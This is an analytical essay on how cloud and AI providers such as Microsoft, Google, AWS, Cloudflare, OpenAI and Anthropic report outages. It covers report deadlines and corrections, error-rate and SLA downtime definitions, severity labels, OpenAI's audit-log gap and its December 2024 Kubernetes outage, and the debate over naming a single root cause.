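Of the big three cloud providers, only Microsoft publishes deadlines, usually 72 hours after mitigation for a preliminary review and 14 days after mitigation for a final one. In 2024, Microsoft said it would "endeavor to publish" the preliminary review "within 3 days of incident mitigation". It did so after an outage of more than eight hours in October 2025. CRN's *Microsoft's Eight-Hour Azure Outage* reports that the preliminary review came out the same week as the outage. The 14-day target is harder to check because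 Microsoft doesn't date its reviews.

Microsoft also removes some reviews from public view. After its Azure OpenAI Service failed in Sweden on 27 and 29 January 2026, Microsoft posted a preliminary review on its public history page and warned that it would delete the review once the final version was ready for Azure Service Health, its personalised page. A later copy of the public page has no entries for January 2026. Microsoft does not treat all AI incidents this way, as it left its review of the September outage in the same region on the public page.

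Google Cloud has no published deadline for its incident reports. Google Cloud's *Get incident reports* limits them to incidents that made one or more products unavailable or severely degraded, and whose impact was global or hit a significant percentage of customer projects in at least one region. To fetch a report automatically, customers must have switched on Google's Service Health API at least 24 hours before the incident began.

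AWS promises to publish public summaries "following the closure of the issue" but doesn't say how soon. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* reported that AWS published its summary of the October 2025 outage after three days, compared with four months for a similarly large event in 2023. Data Center Knowledge found that AWS had not published a summary 30 days after an outage in a single availability zone (a group of data centres within a region). Some customers' executives were pressing them for a plan for the next outage, which they couldn't write without knowing the cause. An AWS spokesperson replied that the company does not publish summaries for every event.

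Cloudflare publishes its full reports much faster. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, its chief executive, Matthew Prince, published a detailed report within hours of the mitigation of its November 2025 outage. Cloudflare (2026) evidently wrote its report on the 20 February 2026 outage the same day, since it includes the sentence "We let you down today."

Google's delays are the easiest to calculate, because every notice in its data feed has a time stamp.

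| Outage | Document | Time after the impact ended |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, 20 October 2025 | Summary | About 3 days |
| Microsoft Azure, October 2025 | Preliminary review | Under 72 hours |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Full report | Hours |
| Cloudflare, 20 February 2026 | Full report | Same day |
| Google Cloud, 16 July 2026 | Full report | 9 days |
| Google Cloud, 20 October 2026 | Preliminary report | 45 hours |
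| Google Cloud, 20 October 2026 | Full report | 7 days |
| Google Cloud, 20 October 2026 | Revised report | 15 days |

The kind of failure partly explains why some reports take longer than others. Cloudflare's February outage began when one of its own changes withdrew about 1,100 blocks of customers' internet addresses, so most of the evidence was in its code and records. For the July outage, Google Cloud (2026) had to explain a cooling failure at a data centre in the Netherlands, and in October it had to examine the electrical equipment at one in London. Faults that make a model's answers worse can take weeks to explain, as some of Claude's did. But AWS's reports have taken from three days to four months, which suggests that priorities matter too.

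A fast report can still be useful to specialists. Lorin Hochstein, a software engineer who writes about incidents, had published comments on Cloudflare's February report by the next day. In *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (Hochstein, 2026), he says he first mistook the fault for a familiar one, a database query with no limit on what it should match. Cloudflare had given enough detail for him to discover his mistake.

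AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), published three days after the outage, leaves part of the cause unexplained, which a later version could have fixed. AWS explains that two copies of an automated system were updating the same internet address records. One copy ran unusually late and overwrote a newer set of records with an older one. The other copy then deleted the older set as out of date, which left a major database service with no address. AWS did not explain why the first copy was so slow, and a month later The Pragmatic Engineer complained that nobody outside AWS had learned the reason. Because AWS published a single summary and didn't label it preliminary, customers had no reason to expect more.

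### When an early account is wrong

The main argument for waiting is that early accounts contain mistakes, and some readers will act on them. Microsoft and Google each published preliminary reports in 2026 that they later changed, and the changes show what kind of mistakes these were.

On 7 February 2026, a transformer failed at a Microsoft data centre in the western United States. The generators started, but a control system failed to switch the site over to them, and the batteries ran out. Some services did not recover for about 20 hours. In its preliminary review, Microsoft blamed part of the delay on network switches that had not recovered properly after power returned, and planned to investigate them. In the final review, Microsoft wrote that network devices "recovered as expected" and dropped the investigation from its list of actions, without mentioning that its account had changed.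 An engineer who read only the preliminary review might have spent weeks checking the same switches in their own data centre.

Microsoft handled another open question in that review much better. It wrote in the preliminary version that many storage servers had failed to start, that it did not know why, and that it would explain this in the final version. In the final version, it explained that the servers needed to download certain files while starting, and the downloads were slow or timed out.

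Corrections can also change the start time of an outage. On 2 and 3 February, a Microsoft job meant to tighten security blocked access to storage that many Azure services needed. Microsoft first said the outage began at 19:46 UTC and later changed this to 18:03. According to the final timeline, 19:46 was when engineers realized that failures in several regions were related. A customer who used the earlier document to search their logs for failed requests would have missed the first 103 minutes.

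Google's London outage has the fullest record, because Google Cloud (2026) keeps every version in the same entry. An underground cable fault cut one of the site's two main power feeds at 05:53 UTC on 20 October, while the other was switched off for repairs. The generators never started, and servers lost power from 06:00, when the batteries ran out. In the preliminary report, Google knew only that the controller had failed to start the generators. A week after the outage, Google could explain that the controller had checked for voltage on the feed under repair at a point before the open switch, where the cable was still live. The controller therefore treated the site as having power.

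Google's preliminary account overstated how well its backup systems had worked. Google wrote that databases with a standby copy, including those in its Cloud SQL and AlloyDB products, had switched over to nearby zones. In its revised report of 4 November, it disclosed that some AlloyDB databases had taken up to 95 minutes to begin switching and that about 4% of them had got stuck. A few Cloud SQL databases did not recover until 18:00 UTC, almost six hours after the incident's official end.

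The revised report was also the first to explain why Apigee X, a product for managing APIs, had failed, so customers waited 15 days to learn the cause. Google had designed the product to survive the loss of one zone by keeping a copy of its data in each of three zones. But a configuration mistake had put two of the copies in the zone that lost power, and the product returned errors for more than seven hours.

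The reports also show weaknesses in Google's live updates. Its monitoring alerted engineers at 06:04, but the first notice on the public page came at 08:35. Google did not mention a power problem there until 11:12, more than five hours after the servers went down. At 09:24 it suggested that customers move their work to another zone or region. It later reported that the neighbouring zones had run short of capacity and some attempts to move had failed, so it would have been better to suggest only another region. Google now plans to issue notices automatically when its alarms indicate a problem at one location.

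In all three cases, the provider identified the trigger correctly from the start. The corrections concerned the start time, the contributing conditions and the performance of backup systems. Three cases are not many, but they suggest that a provider can usually publish the trigger and a rough timeline within days if it marks everything else as open. Waiting for certainty would have spared customers a mistake about network switches, but it would also have kept them from learning about a failed transformer or an unsuitable security job, which Microsoft had correctly identified. The mistake would also have done less harm if Microsoft had announced the correction.

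### Deadlines in law

Several laws use a similar sequence of reports, but companies send these to authorities and the public seldom sees them.

| Law | Who must report | First report | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), EU | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Within 4 hours of classing the incident as major, and within 24 hours of learning of it | Intermediate report within 72 hours of the first, final report within a month of the intermediate one |
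| NIS2 Directive, EU | Essential and important services, including cloud providers | Within 24 hours of learning of it | Fuller notice within 72 hours of learning of it, final report within a month of that notice |
| AI Act, Article 73, EU | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Within 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for the widest or most disruptive incidents | The provider may start with an incomplete report and finish it later |
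| SB 53, California | Developers of the most powerful AI models | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No fixed sequence |
| RAISE Act, New York | Large developers of such models | Within 72 hours | No fixed sequence |

DORA, which has applied since January 2025, affects AI outages mainly through the provider's customers. Under the EU's rules, an incident that affects a critical service is major if it crosses two of the set thresholds. These include more than two hours of downtime for a critical function and harm to more than 10% of the clients who use the service. Suppose a bank uses an AI model to check payments for fraud, and the model goes down for three hours. If the outage crosses both thresholds, the bank must send its intermediate report within 72 hours of its first report, and it will need the provider's help to describe the cause.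 If the provider shares nothing for two weeks, the bank can only tell its regulator that a supplier failed.

NIS2 comes closest to covering ordinary outages. Under the EU's detailed rules for cloud providers, an incident is significant if the service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes, or if availability is limited for more than an hour for over 5% of the service's EU users or over a million of them, whichever is smaller. OpenAI's June 2025 outage, in which about a third of ChatGPT requests failed at the peak, would probably have counted as significant if ChatGPT is legally a cloud computing service, which is debatable. NIS2 also requires companies to warn their users about significant incidents where appropriate, and it lets authorities order a public statement. EU countries had to write the directive into national law by October 2024, and many were late.

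Laws written specifically for AI mostly don't cover outages. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The reporting duty in Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. The EU planned to apply the high-risk rules from August 2026 but has moved to postpone most of them to December 2027 or later. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

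California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These include deaths or injuries after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that greatly raises the risk of catastrophe. The reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, but from 2027 the office must publish an anonymised summary each year. New York's RAISE Act, which also targets severe harm, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. A day-long ChatGPT outage would not normally count under either law.

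So a provider can comply with all five laws and still tell the public nothing about most outages. However, the EU laws are evidence that staged reporting is practical. A bank can file a first report within hours because DORA doesn't require it to know the cause by then.

### A workable schedule

For a broad outage, an AI provider could publish four kinds of document:

1. **A closing note, on the day service recovers.** It should give at least the category of the cause, if the provider knows it, and a calendar date for the next document. Google's closing note in October promised an analysis but no date. OpenAI's "5 business days" is better, but readers have to count the days themselves and know when the notice went up.
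2. **A preliminary report, within 72 hours of mitigation.** It should cover the trigger, the approximate start and end, and the affected products, and it should list the questions that engineers are still working on. Microsoft and Google have both met this deadline, and it would help banks with their DORA reports.
3. **A final report, within 14 days.** The provider should answer each question left open in the preliminary report. If the investigation needs longer, or lawyers want to hold something back, it should publish what it can on the due date and give a new date for the rest.
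4. **A correction, as soon as the provider finds a mistake.** It should go at the top of the report with its own date.

A small incident doesn't need all of this. When the cause is simple and engineers have confirmed it, a closing note of two or three sentences can be enough, as Anthropic's was after its database slowed down in March 2026. A provider that can publish a sound full report on the same day, as Cloudflare does, can skip the preliminary one.

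Every version should have a publication date, and the earlier versions should stay online. Google does both, but it doesn't point out what it has changed. To find the new explanation of the Apigee X failure, a reader had to compare two very long documents. Microsoft replaces its preliminary reviews with the final ones, so most readers of its final review in February couldn't have known that there was anything to compare. A short note at the top would have been enough:

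> **Correction to our preliminary review**
>
> We wrote that some network switches did not restart properly and slowed the recovery. The switches restarted as expected. The main delay came from storage servers that could not download files they needed to start.

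## Stating who was affected, how badly and for how long

OpenAI's write-ups of its 2026 outages usually give times to the minute but are vague about how many people had trouble. OpenAI wrote that login success rates "dropped significantly at peak impact" during the 3 February outage. That could describe a fall from 99% to 90% or from 99% to 10%. A business deciding whether it needs a second provider would treat those two outages very differently.

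### Start and end times

OpenAI handled the timing of the February outage better. It gave a start of 20:12 UTC and two end times, 21:03 for most regions and 23:05 for the last one. The outage therefore lasted 51 minutes for most customers and almost three hours for some. A single duration would have misled one group or the other. OpenAI didn't name the last region to recover, though, so customers had to work out from their own logs which group they were in.

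Trackers that time an outage by its status notices can make it look much longer than it was. OpenAI's statement to WIRED implies about 34 minutes of errors on 3 September, while the tracker Pulsetic lists 1 hour 57 minutes.

OpenAI may have changed the times on its notices after the outage. Pulsetic lists the first notice at 14:58 UTC, but six days after the outage IsDown listed it at 14:43 and the mitigation notice at 15:17. Those are the times OpenAI gave WIRED for the start of the errors and the fix. IsDown also wrote that user complaints started 16 minutes before the first notice, which would be 14:27 by IsDown's times but 14:42 by Pulsetic's. The later time fits errors that began at 14:43 much better. Correcting the time of the impact is useful, but a provider should publish the original time of each notice as well, so that readers can see how long customers waited for it.

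### Shares of requests and shares of users

On 11 September 2026, OpenAI gave an incident an unusually precise title, "1% of ChatGPT Work (mobile/web) turns are failing for existing threads". Henssler (2026), whose status page collects other companies' incident titles, lists it among vaguer titles such as "Elevated errors for ChatGPT users in Europe". OpenAI's title gives the product, the unit (a turn is one message and its reply) and the kind of conversation affected, but readers can't tell from it how many people had a problem.

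Suppose that 1% of requests fail, that each failure is independent of the others, and that a user sends 40 requests. The chance that all 40 succeed is 0.99 multiplied by itself 40 times, so the chance of at least one failure is

1 − 0.99^40 ≈ 0.33

If 1,000 users send 40 requests each and 1% of requests fail independently, about a third of users will have at least one failure. But failures are often related, and may all come from one broken server, one damaged conversation or one group of accounts. The table shows three ways the 400 failures could be distributed among the users.

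| How the failures fall | Users who meet at least one | What happens to those users |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | About 331 | Most have one failure |
| On whole sessions of ten requests | About 39 | Nearly all have ten failures in a row |
| On ten accounts | 10 | Nothing works |

The error rate is 1% in every row. In the first row, automatically retrying each failed request once would reduce a user's chance of a lasting failure from 33% to about 0.4%. In the last row, retrying would not help. The words "existing threads" in OpenAI's title suggest that failures were clustered, since a person with an affected thread might have seen every message fail while new conversations worked.

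A report should give the share of requests that failed and the share of users who had at least one failure, as Anthropic did for a routing fault in 2025. It should also say whether retrying helped. For AI agents, it could add the share of tasks that failed. An agent that calls a model 40 times per task and stops at the first error would fail about a third of its tasks at a 1% error rate.

Retries can distort the error rate too. Suppose 90 users each send one successful request, while ten others are locked out and their apps each try ten times. The service fails 100 of 190 requests, or 53%, but only 10% of its users are affected. Retries added to the load in OpenAI's February outage, so the raw error rate may well have overstated the share of people affected.

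Error rates can understate an outage when people can't log in, because those people send no requests to the models. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI had two periods of login failures, from about 18:18 to 18:40 UTC and from 22:00 to 22:10, when the models' error rate would have looked normal. OpenAI reported the login failures and said that users who were already signed in could carry on and that API completions were not directly affected. That let many readers rule out the incident as the cause of their own problems.

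Peak and average error rates can differ widely. If 60% of requests fail for ten minutes and 4% fail for the next 110, the average over the two hours is about 9%, assuming steady traffic. Readers given only the peak will think most requests failed for two hours, while the average hides the ten minutes when most did. Two hours into OpenAI's outage on 10 June 2025, about 5% of its requests were failing, and the rate for ChatGPT later peaked at 35%. The best solution is a chart of the error rate over time, with downloadable data.

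An overall rate also hides differences between groups. Suppose 90% of requests go to a model that fails 0.1% of the time, and the rest go to one that fails 5% of the time. The provider can truthfully report 99.4% availability, but a customer who uses only the second model gets 95%. A report should therefore divide its figures by product, model, region and plan wherever these made a difference. OpenAI has described such differences in words. It wrote that its Free and Go plans were affected most in February, and on 11 August it opened an incident limited to one plan, *Elevated errors affecting ChatGPT Go conversations* (2026). For a Gemini failure on 27 February 2026, Google named the model versions, the US regions and the global endpoint, and gave a duration of 1 hour 58 minutes, according to a copy kept by the outage tracker Pingoru (2026). But in its summary, Google described the severity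 only as "increased error rates".

### What counts as downtime in a contract

Providers also have to define an outage in their SLAs, and that definition determines who gets money back. Customers can receive quite different credits for two outages in which the same number of requests fail.

AWS averages success rates over five-minute intervals and pays credits when the average falls below 99.9%. Google instead counts minutes of downtime. Under Google Cloud's *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement*, last modified in June 2026, a minute counts as downtime if more than 5% of valid requests fail with a server error and it is part of a run of at least five such minutes. Google promises 99.5% uptime for most models. If uptime falls below that level, it credits 10% of the month's bill for the service, rising to 25% below 99% and 50% below 95%.

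The table applies both rules to three invented outages in a 30-day month. If traffic is steady, the same number of requests fail in each.

| Outage | AWS's figure | AWS's credit | Google's figure | Google's credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All requests fail for 1 hour | 99.86% | 10% | 99.86% | None |
| 10% fail for 10 hours | 99.86% | 10% | 98.61% | 25% |
| 2% fail for 50 hours | 99.86% | 10% | 100% | None |

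AWS's average can be the same for a short total outage and a long partial one. Google's rule treats them differently, but with odd results. Ten hours at a 10% error rate counts as ten hours of complete downtime, while two days at 2% doesn't count at all. Read literally, the rule would also count no downtime for a service that failed completely for four minutes in every ten.

AWS treats any interval in which a customer sends no requests as 100% available. In a total outage of three hours, a customer that keeps sending requests ends the month at 99.58% availability and earns a credit. A customer that switches to another provider after ten minutes ends at 99.98% and gets nothing. To earn the credit, the second customer would have to keep sending some requests to a service it knows is broken.

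Some failures fall outside both definitions. During its outage of 3 June 2026, OpenAI wrongly rejected Codex requests with error code 429, which normally means a program is sending too many requests. AWS counts only code 500 and Google only codes in the 500s, so the same mistake at either company would not have reduced a customer's uptime figure. AWS also excludes outages caused by "underlying software that leads to repeated model crashes or an inoperable model", so a Bedrock customer may need to know the cause of an outage to tell whether AWS owes it a credit.

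Google, unusually, also promises speed. Customers who reserve capacity can claim a credit if Gemini 2.5 Pro's median output falls below 60 tokens (pieces of words) per second in more than 1% of the month's five-minute intervals. The promise covers only three Gemini 2.5 models.

Anthropic's public terms are weaker. In its *Service tiers*, ordinary API requests get "best-effort availability", with no percentage. A higher tier "targets" 99.5% uptime, but Anthropic no longer sells it, and it doesn't cover newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. Customers who haven't negotiated their own contract have no uptime figure to hold Anthropic to.

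Google and AWS both make customers claim their credits, and Google gives them 30 days from when they become eligible. A provider could make claiming easier by publishing the error rate for each five-minute interval, by region and error code.

### Uptime averages

The uptime figures on a status page look like the ones in an SLA but measure something different. OpenAI's figures are averages across all its customers, so one customer's share of failed requests could be much higher or lower, for the same reason as in the two-model example.

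A reported uptime also depends on how the provider combines components. In late 2026, OpenAI's status page gave ChatGPT an uptime of 99.26%, lower than any of the product's 16 components. The worst, Agent, had 99.55%, and Conversations had 99.95%. OpenAI's page runs on incident.io's software, and under the default rule in *Status Pages*, a group is up only when all its components are. The figures fit that rule, although OpenAI doesn't say which rule it uses. A plain average of the same 16 components would be 99.95%, which is much too high for someone who relies on Agent, while 99.26% is too low for someone who only chats with ChatGPT.

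Converting such percentages back into hours is risky. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) reports that the Claude API had about 99.05% availability over 90 days, which it equates with roughly 20 hours of disruption. But Anthropic's page uses Atlassian's software, which counts a partial outage at 30% of its length. If all the disruptions were partial outages, they would have lasted about 68 hours in total. openstatus, another maker of status pages, counts a partial outage at half its length, so the same events would produce a different availability figure there.

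### Severity labels

Outage trackers usually give each incident a one-word severity rating, which is a poor guide to its impact. Pulsetic and IsDown both list OpenAI's afternoon outage of 3 September 2026 as "minor", but IsDown's AI-written summary describes the platform as completely inaccessible to the users who complained. Dhaka Tribune's *ChatGPT hit by widespread outage as reports surge past 43,000* (2026) reports that complaints on the tracking site Downdetector rose from 5,000 to over 22,000 within minutes and kept climbing, while Pulsetic's own count peaked at 11 an hour. Complaint totals depend heavily on how many people know the site, so neither count measures how many users had a problem.

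The word "minor" doesn't appear in OpenAI's three notices about that outage, so it may come from the trackers' own software. The trackers don't share a standard. Earlier the same day, OpenAI had reported six minutes of errors and marked 15 components as partial outages. Pingoru's *ChatGPT Work Mode High Error Rates* (2026) calls this incident minor, while NoCrash calls it a "bigger problem". On 14 October, OpenAI marked two components as having degraded performance, a milder status, but Pingoru's *Degraded performance in Codex and ChatGPT Work* (2026) calls that incident major. Under Atlassian's rule, the first incident would be major and the second minor.

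Providers' own labels are vague too. GitLab (2025) tells its staff to choose "partial outage" when significant parts of a component are not working, which leaves them to decide what is significant. Providers also change their scales. GitHub used to class every incident as at least a partial outage, but in 2026 it added "degraded performance", and incidents with that label don't reduce its uptime figure. The figure could therefore rise without any improvement in the service.

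A severity label adds little to a postmortem that gives the error rates. A provider that keeps using labels should publish a threshold for each, such as "major" for any incident in which more than 20% of requests fail for ten minutes.

Labels based on whether components work are especially bad at describing lost data. A service can lose data while every component on its status page stays green, yet Atlassian says its highest internal severity level can include a loss of customer data.

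### OpenAI's missing audit logs

For about three months, OpenAI failed to record some of the changes customers made to their API accounts. These changes normally appear in an audit log, which OpenAI's *Audit Logs* describes as a list of user actions and configuration changes within an organisation. Security staff use the log to find out, for example, who created an access key and from which internet address.

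OpenAI (2026) traced the gap to November 2025, when it split one large service into several smaller ones. On one of the new services, engineers had not correctly set a value that the software needed to publish audit records, so the software dropped the records. OpenAI learned of the problem from customers. An unrelated fault had disrupted its monitoring, and it had no alarm for a fall in the number of records. Engineers opened an incident at 00:47 UTC on 20 February 2026 (still 19 February in California) and deployed a fix at 03:04.

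The fix saved only future records. OpenAI asked Microsoft's Azure for a detailed history of changes to its database, but Azure had none, and OpenAI's internal copies were incomplete. On 22 February, OpenAI began to reconstruct what it could from the data it still had.

OpenAI's write-up lists 18 affected types of event, including creating and deleting API keys, adding users and changing rate limits. OpenAI also explains that the restored records will never show who made a change or from which address, and that for six types of update it can recover only the latest change to each item. Suppose an intruder raised a project's rate limit in December, used the extra capacity and then put the limit back. The restored log would contain only the second change, without the name of the person who made it.

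OpenAI advises customers investigating this period to check their own identity and change-management records. This is good advice because a company's login system may show who was working at the time. OpenAI also promises to notify affected customers when the recovery is complete.

Other providers could copy most of this. A list of record types is much more useful than a statement that "some logs" are missing, and OpenAI is frank about what it can't recover. But the write-up leaves out several things that a security team would need:

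- **The start date.** "November 2025" leaves up to a month of uncertainty, so the gap lasted somewhere between 12 and 16 weeks. Anthropic's warning about unsaved messages in September 2026 gave the exact window.
- **The scale.** OpenAI gives neither the number of customers affected nor the share of records it lost.
- **A date for the notifications.** Until then, a customer who has heard nothing can't tell whether its log is complete or OpenAI is still working on it.
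- **Any check for misuse.** OpenAI doesn't say whether it looked for suspicious activity in the affected accounts.

The missing names also make the restored log harder to search. Customers can normally filter the log by the person or key responsible for a change, but this filter would presumably skip every restored record. A customer investigating a former employee could get no results and wrongly conclude that the person had changed nothing. OpenAI should have warned customers about this, and it could mark the restored records as incomplete.

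## Explaining the cause

A full explanation of an incident covers what triggered the failure, how the trigger led step by step to the errors users saw, what let the failure spread, why tests and alarms missed it, and why recovery took as long as it did.

Engineers usually find the trigger first, as Microsoft and Google did in their preliminary reports. The mechanism takes longer to work out, and it is easy to describe too briefly. For example, "A configuration change caused elevated errors" doesn't explain how the change led to the errors, so an engineer at another company can't tell whether their own system has the same weakness.

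OpenAI's explanation of its missing audit logs is short but has most of these parts, including why nobody at the company noticed the gap for about three months.

### Four questions for readers

Outsiders can't inspect a provider's systems, but they can check whether its explanation fits the facts it has published. They can ask:

1. Why did the failure begin when it did?
2. Why did it affect these users and not others?
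3. Why did it grow as large as it did?
4. Why did it end when it did?

In Surfing Complexity's *The problem with a root cause is that it explains too much* (2024), Lorin Hochstein points out that weaknesses are always present in a system and may never cause an incident. A defect that has been in the code for a year can't explain by itself why the service failed on a particular afternoon, so the provider also has to say what changed that day. Microsoft did this for its Swedish outage, explaining that an update at a busy time of day exposed two existing defects.

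Readers can check whether the provider has described how the fault spread by asking whether its explanation accounts for which users were affected and the size of the incident. If a provider blames a bad update but only European customers had trouble, it should say whether the update went only to Europe or whether something protected everyone else.

How an incident ends is often the best evidence of its cause. If engineers undo a change and the errors stop at once, the failure probably depended on that change. If the errors were already falling before they undid it, something else may have ended them.

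OpenAI attributed its incident of 3 September 2026 to a "routing error", which answers none of the four questions. Readers can't tell what changed at 14:43 UTC, which requests were misrouted or how OpenAI fixed the problem.

### OpenAI's outage of 11 December 2024

On 11 December 2024, all of OpenAI's services failed or slowed badly in an outage that began at 23:16 UTC and lasted 4 hours 22 minutes. OpenAI's write-up covers every part of a causal explanation, so it is a good test case.

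OpenAI runs its models on hundreds of clusters, groups of machines that work together. It manages the clusters with Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines. Each cluster has a control plane, which administers the cluster, and a data plane, which does the work for users. Engineers and programs send instructions to the control plane through its API servers. Programs find one another through DNS, a directory that turns names into network addresses.

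The failure developed in five steps:

1. OpenAI deployed a new telemetry service, a program that collects measurements, to give its engineers a better view of the control planes. This was part of an effort to improve reliability.
2. The service's configuration made every machine in a cluster send expensive requests to the API servers.
3. The requests overwhelmed the API servers, and the control plane went down in most of the large clusters.
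4. Users noticed nothing at first, because each machine had a temporary copy of the addresses it had recently looked up. These copies expired over about 20 minutes.
5. The machines then had to ask the DNS servers for fresh addresses, which put even more load on the control plane. Programs could no longer find one another, and ChatGPT, the API and the video generator Sora stopped working.

OpenAI had tried the service on a test cluster the day before without any trouble. A little arithmetic shows how that could happen. The cost of each request grew with the size of the cluster. If a cluster has N machines, and each sends a request whose cost is proportional to N, then

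total load ∝ N × N = N²

A cluster with 100 times as many machines as the test cluster would get 10,000 times the load. OpenAI doesn't give the size of its test cluster, but it says its large clusters have thousands of machines.

OpenAI's other checks missed the problem. Its engineers had worried that the telemetry service would use too much processing power or memory, so they measured both in every cluster, but not the load on the API servers. During the rollout they monitored the health of the services that users depend on. Those services stayed healthy until the saved addresses expired, so the rollout continued.

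The table gives OpenAI's timeline, converted from Pacific time.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:23 | Engineers approve the change, and automatic deployment starts |
| 22:51 | The change begins to reach the clusters |
| 23:13 | Alerts go off |
| 23:16 | Customers have the first minor problems, and engineers identify the cause |
| 23:20 | The change has reached every cluster |
| 23:27 | Engineers start moving traffic away from the affected clusters |
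| 23:40 | The impact peaks |
| 00:36 | The first cluster recovers |
| 01:36 | The API has mostly recovered |
| 01:45 | ChatGPT has mostly recovered |
| 03:38 | All clusters have recovered |

OpenAI knew the cause within minutes but took hours to act on it. Engineers needed the control plane to remove the telemetry service, but that service had overloaded the control plane. They tried to regain access by making the clusters smaller, blocking network access to the API servers, and adding more API servers, all at the same time. Once they regained access, they could remove the service. Some clusters still didn't recover by themselves, because many programs tried to download what they needed at the same moment and exceeded the limits.

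OpenAI explains the timing well. The impact peaked 20 minutes after the rollout finished, which is how long the last saved addresses should have lasted. However, OpenAI says in the main text that it deployed the service at 23:12, while its timeline has the rollout starting 21 minutes earlier. Both times could be right if the service reached the largest clusters at 23:12, but OpenAI doesn't say so.

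It is less clear why the outage grew so large. The rollout continued for seven minutes after the first alerts and for four minutes after engineers had identified the cause. OpenAI doesn't explain why nobody stopped it, though engineers may have tried and failed. OpenAI credits all three of its measures together for ending the outage, so an engineer facing the same lockout can't tell which to try first.

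### What Render thought was missing

In *Breaking down OpenAI's outage*, David Mauskop (2024), an engineer at the cloud-hosting company Render, disputed OpenAI's statement that DNS needs the Kubernetes API server to look up addresses. According to Mauskop, a DNS server needs the API server only when it starts. After that, it can answer from its own memory even if the control plane is down. OpenAI's DNS servers should therefore have kept working unless something made them restart.

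Render had learned this from its own outage in January 2022. A control plane in Frankfurt became overloaded, and at first customers only had trouble with operations such as deploying new code. Then Render's engineers rebooted the control plane's machines, which also ran the DNS servers. The DNS servers couldn't start again without the API server, and requests to customers' running services began to fail.

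Mauskop guessed that OpenAI also ran its DNS servers on control-plane machines, which is the default in a common Kubernetes set-up tool. The surge in load might have forced them to restart, or OpenAI's engineers might have restarted them while adding API servers. The surge fits OpenAI's timeline better, at least for the first failures, because customers already had problems in the minute when engineers identified the cause. But OpenAI says that load on its DNS servers multiplied, so they may have kept running and been overwhelmed.

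The difference matters to other companies, which might conclude from OpenAI's write-up that Kubernetes can't look up addresses without its control plane and start planning an expensive redesign. If Mauskop is right, they could avoid much of the danger by changing a few lines of configuration so that DNS runs on other machines.

Render had made that change after 2022. In May 2024, seven months before OpenAI's outage, a telemetry service overwhelmed several of Render's control planes, and Render says it contained the damage because its DNS servers were elsewhere. The comparison is imperfect because the two companies' systems differ in many ways, but a very similar trigger caused a minor incident at Render and a total outage at OpenAI, so the trigger alone can't explain the size of OpenAI's outage.

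### The case for naming one root cause

OpenAI wrote that "the root cause was a new telemetry service configuration". Further down, it called the outage "a confluence of multiple systems and processes failing simultaneously" and listed the inadequate tests, the saved addresses and the lockout. If all of these were necessary for the outage, it isn't obvious why only the configuration counts as the root cause.

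Part of the confusion is that engineers use "root cause" both during an incident and in the postmortem, and the dispute is about its use in the postmortem. OpenAI's timeline uses it in the first way, with "root cause identified" at 23:16, long before anyone could have analysed the outage. Hochstein's *Making peace with "root cause" during anomaly response* (Surfing Complexity, 2020) defends this use. When engineers say during an incident that they haven't found the root cause, their colleagues understand them to mean that something is wrong and they don't know what.

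The best argument for naming one cause is that readers want a short answer and will make up their own if the provider doesn't supply one. In *OpenAI's postmortem for API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) called the telemetry system the "culprit", then ended his short summary with "It's always DNS." A single cause also gives engineers an obvious first thing to fix.

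Many teams look for that cause with the "five whys", a method from Toyota in which investigators ask why a problem occurred, then ask why about the answer, and so on about five times. Applied to OpenAI's outage, it might go like this:

1. Why did ChatGPT fail? Its programs couldn't find one another.
2. Why not? Their address lookups depended on the control plane, which was down.
3. Why was it down? Thousands of machines had sent it expensive requests.
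4. Why did they do that? The telemetry service's configuration made them.
5. Why did OpenAI deploy that configuration? The test cluster was too small to show the problem.

This chain of questions takes a few minutes and leads to a sensible repair, testing on a larger cluster. But at the second step the team could have asked why address lookups depended on the control plane, and ended up redesigning DNS instead. The chain also doesn't lead to the lockout, because it begins with why ChatGPT failed, and the lockout explains why it stayed down.

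### The case against it

The best-known objection to naming a single root cause comes from the doctor Richard Cook's *How Complex Systems Fail*, a short treatise on accidents in medicine and other hazardous work. Such systems have many layers of defence, and one fault rarely gets through all of them. A serious accident therefore needs several faults together, each necessary but not enough on its own. Cook concludes that calling one of them the root cause is "fundamentally wrong" and reflects a social need to blame something specific. Hochstein makes the same argument about software in *Why incidents can't be monocausal* (Surfing Complexity, 2019), reasoning that if any one of the usual faults could bring a system down, the system would be down all the time.

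Not every necessary condition belongs in a postmortem. OpenAI's outage also depended on the servers having electricity, but readers don't need to be told that. A writer has to select, and it is reasonable to give special attention to whatever changed just before the failure. The postmortem should still cover more than this trigger, because other conditions explain how large the outage was and how long it lasted. Without the telemetry configuration there would have been no outage, without the dependence on the control plane it would have been smaller, and without the lockout it would have been shorter.

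Cook also doubts that fixing the last failure before an accident helps much, because the mix of hidden faults keeps changing and an identical accident is already very unlikely. This argument is less convincing for software, which can repeat a mistake exactly, as OpenAI's deployment system did on 25 July 2026.

John Allspaw, an engineer who writes about web operations, brought Cook's ideas to that field. In *How Complex Systems Fail* (Kitchen Soap, 2009), he called Cook's text required reading. In *Each necessary, but only jointly sufficient* (Kitchen Soap, 2012), he wrote that for complex systems "there is no root cause", and compared looking for one to looking for the root cause of a success. He still thought then that the five whys could help a team start thinking critically, but in *The Infinite Hows (or, the Dangers Of The Five Whys)* (Kitchen Soap, 2014), he wanted to discard the method.

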